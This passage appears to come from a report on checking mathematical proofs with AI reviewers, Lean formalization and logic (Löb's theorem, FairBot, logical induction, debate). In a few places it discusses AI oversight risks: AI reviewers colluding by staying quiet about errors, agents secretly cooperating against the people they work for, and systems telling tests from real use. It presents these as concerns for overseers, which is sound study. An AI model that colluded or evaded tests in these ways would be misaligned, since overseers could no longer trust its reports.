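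Mochizuki's theory gives different labels to copies of the same mathematical objects and keeps the copies apart. Scholze and Stix treated the copies as identical and obtained a contradiction. Mochizuki replies that their simplification omits essential parts of the theory. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, shares the critics' doubts. In a comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, Boyd compares the labels to putting the two sides of a faulty expression on separate computers, so that neither shows an error message.

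Such long disputes are unusual. Another commenter there, DL, reports pointing out eight to ten errors in announced proofs over ten years. The authors typically thought for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap. The abc dispute has instead gained another position. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix are also wrong, and that his own work supplies what is missing. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's argument.

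Two groups are now trying to formalize the theory. One is Project LANA, an international team based at ZEN University in Japan, which has worked on it at full scale since September 2024. According to the project's July 2026 interim report, as described in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still find the step from 3.11 to 3.12 unclear. For example, the original papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of the same kind of volume are "tautologically equivalent". The project suspends judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture and does not rule out a real gap.

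Mochizuki leads the other attempt. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out five stages and places the work in the early, "skeletal" part of the first. He values Lean mainly as a way to communicate the theory's logic, which he considers simple, to people who doubt it. His unreleased code covers the last part of the disputed step, starting from "3.11.5", an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the original papers. Completing this code would still leave the passage from 3.11 to 3.11.5 unproved.

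Timothy Chow points out in another comment on Woit's post that a finished Lean proof of the conjecture would end the main controversy at once. But failure to produce one would prove nothing, because Mochizuki could blame the people who tried or Lean itself. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture could refute his claim, and Chow doubts that anybody expects one. So formal proof can confirm a contested argument, but it can't show that a text contains no proof.

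### What formalization found in the classification of finite simple groups

Few proofs have had as many expert readers as the classification of finite simple groups, so its errors are a useful measure of what experts miss. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the translation into Lean exposed mostly minor problems, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. The team also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages.

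The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. John Walter's 1986 argument for it relied on a claim that a certain class of groups is closed under an operation. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, which is fairly small by the standards of the subject. Axiom's team worked with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap, building on work Solomon had published in 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

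Experts had found a much larger gap without a machine. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one important case was missing. Mathematicians closed it in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Readers have also steadily corrected the books that rewrite the proof in a more unified form. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) thank 18 people for finding errors in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*.

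This record supports Thurston's view that a community can be right about a theorem while its documents contain mistakes. Anyone who cited the classification over those decades was relying on a true theorem, but a specialist who used Walter's closure claim for another purpose could have proved something false. The record is also too incomplete for calculating a detection rate for human readers, since nobody counted the errors that referees removed before publication.

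### Masullo's 940-page draft

On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his Lean proof, another proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis appeared, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted it a year earlier than planned. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that his colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months, that Masullo was incorporating Conrad's extensive feedback, and that the draft was "so far looking good". According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

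A person would have to read almost two pages a minute to finish 940 pages in eight hours. AI systems can search a long argument much faster than an expert can, but it is less clear that they searched this one better, because a model that reports problems in every long draft would also have reported problems here. Conrad may have found many problems himself, since he was helping to improve a draft, not refereeing a finished paper. Nobody has published how many people ran AI models on the file, how many objections turned out to be wrong, or whether Masullo can repair the rest.

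Reputation gave conflicting signals, neither of which could show a reader which page to check. Vakil had great faith in Conrad's judgement. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage had heard second-hand of earlier, even more ambitious claims by Masullo, and doubted that anything would come of them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) stresses that the two have never met and that such doubt is a healthy response to any claim of this kind. The post also criticizes Vakil for seeming to lend the authority of his office to an unverified proof.

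If an AI model reports that a lemma on a particular page fails for a particular group, a specialist can check that case without trusting the model. A specific counterexample proves that an argument is flawed, just as the factorization 83 × 97 proves that 8051 is composite. A reviewer's report of finding no errors comes with no such proof, so its value depends entirely on how often the reviewer misses errors.

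### Measured error rates

Researchers can measure miss rates by giving reviewers work with known errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the referees found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Training helped only slightly. These were medical papers, so the rate may differ for proofs. Referees may also have stopped listing errors after finding enough to reject a paper, so they may have noticed more than 29%.

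Mathematicians disagree even about short arguments. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid, and their answers differed substantially. Those who had accepted the proof usually didn't change their minds when shown an objection others had raised. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how much a proof may leave unsaid, which closer attention would not have resolved.

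AI systems did poorly in early tests. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade AI answers to the six problems of that year's US mathematical olympiad, which require full proofs. AI models grading the same answers gave scores up to 20 times as high as the human graders did. In *BrokenMath* (2025), three members of the same group altered theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

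*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors instead of planted ones. The test used 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the other problems it reported may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, so the 6.1% figure probably understates its accuracy.

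Later that year Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 over published AI research papers and had experts examine 316 of its reports. They confirmed 263. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the papers had all passed peer review. Together with Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests of AI judges on Lean translations, this gives four measurements of how often an AI reviewer's complaint is justified:

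| What the AI examined | Who decided whether a complaint was justified | Justified complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with known serious errors (Son and colleagues) | Comparison with the known errors | At least 6.1% |
| Published AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | Human experts | 263 of 316, or 83% |
| Lean translations by GPT-5.2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Human reviewers | 54 of 67, or 81% |
| Lean translations by newer models (Zhang and colleagues) | Two AI models | 4 of 54, or 7% |

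These figures vary so much partly because the tests counted different things. The last two rows also differ because the newer translators made far fewer real errors. An overseer can't assume that a reviewer's accuracy in one setting will hold in another.

False alarms take time to investigate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The tests from 2025 are weak evidence of how many errors the best models of late 2026 would catch, since those models are far more capable. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe research on the error rate of AI review as active but still early.

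### Why agreement can mislead

An overseer who can't find a reliable reviewer may use several unreliable ones and reject a proof if any of them finds a flaw. If five reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

Now suppose that 10% of flaws are invisible to all five, and that each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer misses a visible flaw:

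1. A reviewer misses every invisible flaw and a fraction *q* of the visible ones, so 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, which gives *q* = 1/9.
2. All five miss a flaw if it is invisible, or if it is visible and each of them happens to miss it. The chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.100015, or about 10%.

That is more than 300 times the independent figure, yet anyone who tested the reviewers separately would measure the same 20% in both cases.

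Suppose 10% of proofs are flawed, and each reviewer misses 20% of flawed proofs but never objects to a sound one. After one approval, the chance that the proof is flawed is 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. Four more approvals would reduce this to about one in 28,000 if the reviewers' errors were independent, but only to 1.1% if a shared blind spot hid 10% of flawed proofs from all of them.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting. His *jury theorem* assumes that each voter is independently right with the same probability, above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of flaws, a majority vote of three reviewers catches 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%, and a majority vote of five catches 94.2%.

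The theorem assumes that voters err independently, which is false if they share a blind spot. They all miss the flaws in that blind spot, so extra votes only help catch the others. A majority of five then catches 89.0% of flaws, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 90%.

Rejecting a proof after a single objection catches more flaws than majority voting, but it also rejects more sound proofs. If each of five reviewers independently objects to 10% of sound proofs, at least one will object to 41% of them. The rule rejects far fewer sound proofs when reviewers have to give a specific objection that somebody can check.

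### How far AI models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

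Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the study measures how much they agree beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time about whether a proof is flawed will agree 68% of the time if their errors are independent, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If they agree 82% of the time instead, κ is about 0.44, where 0 means that their errors are independent and 1 means that they always agree. The study's own measure also uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer. By that measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

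These results are a serious warning, but they don't give an error rate for proof review. Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option may tempt people and models alike. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, good models all give the same correct answer and are marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which could explain some of the trend towards similar mistakes.

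Son and colleagues, however, found that a model run eight times on the same papers rarely caught the same errors again. Even copies of one model may therefore catch different flaws. If each run independently caught 20% of the flaws, eight runs would catch 83%. But the runs would also produce different false alarms, and models that find mostly different flaws may still all miss some of the same ones.

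Pairwise comparisons don't determine how much a larger panel would help. A strict blind spot is an extreme assumption, since flaws may range smoothly from obvious to subtle. A simple model of this range assigns each flaw a number *u*, chosen evenly between 0 and 1, and each reviewer independently misses the flaw with probability *u*⁴. The average of *u*⁴ is 1/5, so each reviewer again misses 20% of flaws. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss a flaw is the average of *u*⁴ⁿ, which is 1/(4*n* + 1).

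| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with 10% of flaws invisible | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 | Practically 0% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

The last two columns are identical for one reviewer and for two, and κ is 0.44 in both. But in one column an overseer gains almost nothing from adding reviewers after the second, while in the other a panel of twenty misses only about one flaw in eighty.

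### Whether different reviewers restore independence

The simplest remedy is to use models from different developers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, since models from the same company share more errors, but that it helps least with the most accurate models, which an overseer would most want to use.

A less accurate second reviewer can be more useful if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. In both examples of shared errors, the second reviewer catches only 44% of the flaws that the first one missed, and the pair misses 11.1% of all flaws. A weaker reviewer that misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the first, would reduce the pair's misses to 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. An overseer should therefore choose a second reviewer for its record on the flaws that the first one misses.

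A copy of the author is a particularly poor choice of reviewer. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result, and many AI systems revise their work until their own review finds nothing wrong. This removes the flaws the model can detect, so those that remain are mostly ones it can't. In the example with a strict blind spot, the model can't detect half the flaws that survive one review, or nearly all of those that survive five. Another copy's approval may then add almost no evidence that the work is correct, even if that copy is completely confident. Gusev and Bernal Neira make a related point about people. They write that journals assume authors have checked their own work, and that when nobody has, no amount of later review replaces that first check.

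The evidence is better for combining different methods. Lean confirmed two errors in Zhang and colleagues' study that most of the human reviewers had missed, and formalization exposed Walter's false claim after nearly 40 years. Human and AI readers also rejected many translations that had compiled in Lean. These methods fail for different reasons. Reviewers can lose concentration or defer to a famous author, while a kernel can't detect a wrong definition that a reader who knows the subject may notice. Using checkers with different code doesn't guarantee that one will catch an error, though, since Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proofs. Assigning one AI system to attack another's argument, as in debate, may also expose flaws that a neutral review would miss.

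Adding human reviewers helps if they read independently. A person who sees an AI system's favourable report first may check less carefully, as Voevodsky's readers did when they trusted him. People and language models may also miss the same errors, because the models learned from what people wrote. For example, both are likely to miss a false claim that every textbook repeats.

A direct test would give the same set of arguments to every reviewer separately and record which flaws each one catches. The set would include sound arguments to measure false alarms, and reviewers would get credit only for identifying the faulty step. Researchers could compare five copies of one model with five models from different developers, and with mixed panels that include people and formal checks. The important measure is the share of flaws that every member of a panel misses, and how that share falls as the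 panel grows. Out of 400 flaws, about 40 would get past all five reviewers if there were a tenth that none of them could detect, but only about 19 would if difficulty varied smoothly as in the table.

The flaws should not all be planted, because people can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of. Errors that formalization exposed in old papers would be better, since expert readers had already missed them. The 34 deviations in the classification of finite simple groups are good candidates, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*) have already put an errata page online. Models trained from now on may remember the answers, so researchers would have to use older models or unpublished errors.

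## Can one reasoner prove that another is reliable?

An error rate measures how often a reviewer has been wrong so far, but the next argument may be of a kind the reviewer was never tested on. A proof that a reasoner never reports anything false would cover every future argument. Two results in logic, from 1931 and 1955, strictly limit who can give such a proof.

### Checking one proof and trusting all of them

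Suppose two reasoners both use *Peano arithmetic*, or PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If one sends the other a proof of a sentence φ, the receiver can check each line and then have its own proof of φ, even if it doesn't trust the sender. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) applies this kind of checking to an AI agent that can rewrite its own code, including code close to the part that computes its score. A fixed program rechecks each proof together with the statement it is supposed to prove, instead of relying on the agent's reports of success. It also rejects commands that would let the agent substitute a different theorem.

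Accepting in advance whatever the sender will prove is a much bigger commitment. For every sentence φ, the receiver then needs the principle "if the sender proves φ, then φ is true". The receiver might want this principle because it has no time to check every proof, or because it must decide today whether to switch on a system that will act next year.

If the sender uses stronger axioms than the receiver, accepting even a single proof requires some trust. Suppose the sender uses PA+1, which is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent (that it doesn't prove a contradiction). If the sender's proof of φ uses this axiom, a receiver that uses PA can still check every line, but it learns only that φ holds if PA is consistent. To conclude φ, the receiver has to accept the extra axiom, and rechecking the proof won't help it decide whether to do so.

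### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A proof can be stored as a number, just as a computer file can, so PA can express claims about its own proofs as claims about numbers. The PA sentence □φ means "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". PA ⊢ φ is the claim, made from outside the system, that PA proves φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥, "there is no PA proof of ⊥", means that PA is consistent.

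Kurt Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* (1931) says that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent:

> If PA ⊢ ¬□⊥, then PA ⊢ ⊥.

*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ itself:

> If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Both theorems also hold for stronger systems if a program can list their axioms. Gödel's theorem is Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥.

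The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about PA. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA proves that anyone with proofs of "α implies β" and of α can combine them into a proof of β. And PA proves □α → □□α, which is the first fact stated inside the system. The proof also needs a sentence ψ that says "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gödel's methods supply one, so PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. It then proves each of these lines:

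1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by combining a proof of line 1 with a proof of ψ.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by combining proofs again.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. ψ, because line 6 is exactly what ψ says.
8. □ψ, because PA has just proved ψ.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

It follows that a consistent system can't prove, for every sentence, that provability in the system implies truth. If PA could, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, so it can prove that φ's provability implies its truth only when φ is already provable.

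*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) used the Riemann hypothesis as an example because it was still open. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless statement "If the hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. The example works equally well with any sentence whose truth is unknown.

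Löb's theorem doesn't show that Peano arithmetic (PA) is unreliable. Mathematicians have used PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and stronger systems such as set theory prove that it is consistent. That record of use is a form of social verification, and the proof in set theory is convincing only to someone who already trusts set theory. A formal proof can show that a statement follows from the axioms, but at least part of our confidence in the axioms has to come from somewhere else.

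### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an AI agent deciding whether to build a successor or rewrite itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project on the problem, asks more generally, "when can one intelligence trust another?"

Imagine an agent that acts only if it can prove in PA that the action is safe, and suppose that somebody has managed to define "safe". The agent considers building a successor with the same rule and the same axioms but a faster computer. To approve it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can prove that the successor takes an action *b* only after proving "*b* is safe". To conclude that *b* really is safe, it needs

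> □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that its successor's actions are safe only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. It would have to work through the successor's decisions in advance, which would leave little reason to have a successor. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent can't approve the successor even when both follow exactly the same standards, and it has the same difficulty with its own future self.

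The agent could start with stronger axioms. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain ends. An agent that started with T₁₀₀ and rewrote itself every day would have to stop after 100 days. Its logic would also get weaker with each rewrite, although the rewrites were meant to improve the agent.

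Yudkowsky illustrated a problem with trust that never runs out, called the *procrastination paradox*. An agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that it can safely wait, because its successor will either press the button or wait only after proving that somebody will press it. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Another approach is to keep part of the system fixed. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls such a test a "proof-carrying gate". If the gate itself never changes, the system never has to approve a new logic. Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite any part of itself, however, and the obstacle returns if it has to decide whether to trust a new gate. A commenter on *Seeking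 Collaborators* would be more excited about research that assumes a fixed top level, because the rest of the AI could still become very powerful. But the system can't repair a flaw in the fixed part, and the gate rejects useful changes that nobody can prove are useful.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so the successor may make some errors and the guarantee eventually expires. Limits of this kind avoid the contradiction. For any fixed number *n*, PA can prove that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in 0 = 1, since there are only finitely many such proofs to check. But PA's proof of this may itself be long. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report that nobody seems to know whether about *n* symbols are enough. A reasoner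 might therefore need more effort to prove that its next million steps are reliable than to carry them out.

### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

The obstacle rules out trusting everything another reasoner proves, but one program may still be able to prove a particular fact about what another program will do, and Löb's theorem can help with this.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the standard analysis both defect. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code, one possible strategy is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself. Two copies would then cooperate, but an extra comment in one program's code would make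 both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they play each other, because each one's choice seems to depend on a proof about the other's.

To see what happens, take two FairBots written by different people. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

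1. □A → B and □B → A. This is how the two programs work.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot's search succeeds and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. Line 4 has the same form as the principle that caused trouble for the agent and its successor. The agent needed that principle for every possible action but could prove it only for actions it had already proved safe. The FairBots need it for only one sentence, where it follows from their code.

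FairBot is also safe from exploitation as long as its axioms are true. It cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, so it never gets a payoff of 0. Two FairBots don't need the same axioms to cooperate. One that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. But an opponent could exploit the FairBot whose axiom is false. Suppose the opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The false axiom implies that the opponent will cooperate, so this FairBot cooperates, and the opponent defects.

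FairBot also has the opposite weakness, since it cooperates with a program that always cooperates when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test, but PrudentBot needs the stronger axioms of PA+1 to prove that it does. FairBot defects against the constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency.

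### Limited computers and fragile results

Barasz and colleagues let their programs search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit on proof length. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a claim that depends on *k*. Critch's theorem is that if a system proves □_f(*k*) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The length limit *f*(*k*) has to grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*, partly because writing down *k* takes about that many digits.

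For FairBots that search proofs of up to *k* characters, *p*(*k*) is the claim that two of them cooperate, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. They therefore cooperate once *k* is large enough, but nobody has worked out how large. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this among the field's open problems. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two FairBots would cooperate, and none of them gave the right answer for a valid reason.

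Finding a proof is also difficult. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a program can't try them in order. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the programs could finish almost immediately by trying the proof of their own cooperation first. Their designers would need to know which proof to look for.

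Critch and colleagues also show that a small change in a program's rule can reverse the outcome. FairBot with a length limit defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. The mirror-image program, whose rule sounds friendlier, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. But two copies of it defect, because the prediction that they will defect is self-fulfilling.

| First program | Second program | Outcome with a large enough limit |
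|---|---|---|
| Defects unless it proves the other cooperates | Same | Both cooperate |
| Cooperates unless it proves the other defects | Same | Both defect |
| Defects unless it proves the other cooperates | Cooperates unless it proves the other defects | The first defects and the second cooperates |
| Defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other defects" | Always cooperates | The first defects and the second cooperates |

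The third outcome was a conjecture in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it in 2026 for a system in which the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" play symmetrical roles. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each of these two programs into the other, so they must make opposite choices. The first program is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects.

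In the 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues labelled the last matchup "easy" and gave the answer as mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues, who checked their results in Lean, found that this is wrong. The second program never defects, so "if I cooperate, the other defects" is true only if the first program defects. If the first program proves this conditional, it defects, which makes the conditional true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the first program defects even though the second cooperates. Three experts missed this in a two-line example, so an overseer shouldn't rely on intuition about what such programs will do.

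A program can also lose out because its cooperation is hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everybody except one particular opponent. It cooperates with the limited FairBot only because its own search for a proof fails, and FairBot would have to prove that failure within its length limit. Whether FairBot can depends on the open question about short consistency proofs. If it can't, FairBot defects against a program that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues regard the general effect as useful because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

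### Confidence instead of proof

A reasoner that can't prove its own conclusions reliable may still have good reason to expect that most of them are true. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant et al., 2016) makes this precise. It describes a *logical inductor*, which gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it each day, while a slower process lists proved sentences.

Levine explains the idea as a stock market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the inductor's probability for that sentence. The inductor has to set prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it priced each sentence of the form "the *n*th decimal digit of π is 7" at 50 cents, and only a tenth of these sentences were true, a trader who sold one share of each would make an average of 40 cents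 per share forever. To prevent this, the prices have to move towards 10 cents.

The same requirement gives a form of self-trust. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor considers φ at least 95% likely on the assumption that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely. This holds even if it now thinks φ is unlikely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that an inductor doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. If it did, a trader could profit from the predictable change in price.

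Self-reference causes a problem here too, but a limited one. An example is the sentence "on a certain future day, the inductor will consider this sentence less than 50% likely". If the price that day is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share was too cheap. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the share was too expensive. The price settles extremely close to 50 cents. If the inductor were told that its future price will be *exactly* 50 cents, it would conclude that the sentence is almost certainly false, and so would disagree with its future self. If it were told only that the price will be very close to 50 cents, it would assign the sentence a probability of about 50%. The self-trust theorem therefore avoids the contradiction by giving the inductor only slightly imprecise information about its future beliefs.

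The guarantee leaves out much of what an overseer would want. It applies only in the long run and doesn't specify when the beliefs become dependable. Before then, the inductor can make any finite number of serious mistakes. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The self-trust theorem covers only the inductor's own future beliefs, so it doesn't justify placing the same trust in another reasoner's 95% confidence.

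Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, consider trust between agents that reason with probabilities, including trust between people and AI systems. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of trust, but their results depend on strong assumptions, including that rewards depend only on what agents do, not on how they think, and that the agent doesn't get stuck in a bad arrangement with itself.

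Demski and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that twice chooses between a red and a green button, with its memory erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and earn $5 instead of $10. They admit that one of their theorems in effect assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present their results as preliminary sketches, far from practical advice. Their definition of trust also has a limit that better theorems wouldn't remove. An agent with harmful goals may have no wish to modify a successor that shares them, so its trust doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust that successor.

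### AI systems trained from data

None of these theorems applies directly to a language model. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no set of axioms determines what it will do next. Löb's theorem is therefore no reason to think that one model can't trust another, and we can't use the FairBot result to predict that two models will cooperate.

Critch and colleagues expect their results to extend further than this suggests. Their proofs require abilities such as deriving beliefs from other beliefs and representing those derivations and the resources they take, which they argue any highly general reasoner is likely to have. They also show that the results don't require complete certainty. If each of two programs cooperates with probability *q* after proving that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which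 is 80% when *q* is 90%.

A language model could have all the listed abilities and still not behave like FairBot. It could write out all five lines of the FairBot derivation correctly and then defect. The derivation starts from □A → B, which anyone can confirm by reading FairBot's code, but nobody can confirm by reading a model's weights that it will cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Developers can recover part of the guarantee by putting the model inside an ordinary program that acts only when a checker accepts a proof, as in the self-modifying Lean agents. They can then prove properties of the outer program that hold whatever the model does, but only for actions whose requirements somebody can state formally.

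Duclaux and colleagues study a case closer to that of trained systems, in which players learn only part of what is in each other's code. They prove that if each player could always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Seeing part of the other program helps only if the visible part constrains what that program will do.

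Tests of AI systems can fail for the same reason. An overseer who judges models by their answers to a set of test questions can't tell apart two models that give the same answers but behave differently everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter bad behaviour only if the system can't distinguish the test questions from real use.

AI systems that can read each other may use what they learn to collude, so making them easier to read is not always safer. Levine warns that AI agents that can see into each other could secretly cooperate against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation when the programs could read each other completely, and with partial reading, cooperation generally rose with the amount they could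 see. These were very simple programs in a single game, but "cooperation" between an AI system and its AI reviewer could mean that the reviewer keeps quiet about errors. An overseer who uses one AI system to check another therefore has a reason to limit what the two can learn about each other, while learning as much as possible about both.

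## Settling informal arguments by structured debate

An AI reviewer has less reason to keep quiet about an author's errors if it earns a reward for exposing them. In *structured debate*, two AI systems argue over a claim, and a judge, possibly an overseer or a weaker AI system, decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, only the step that the opponent points to as weak. Debate may be a middle way between formal proof and social verification. The argument still has to break down into small steps, but a person can judge them without anyone translating them into Lean.

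### Proof by questioning

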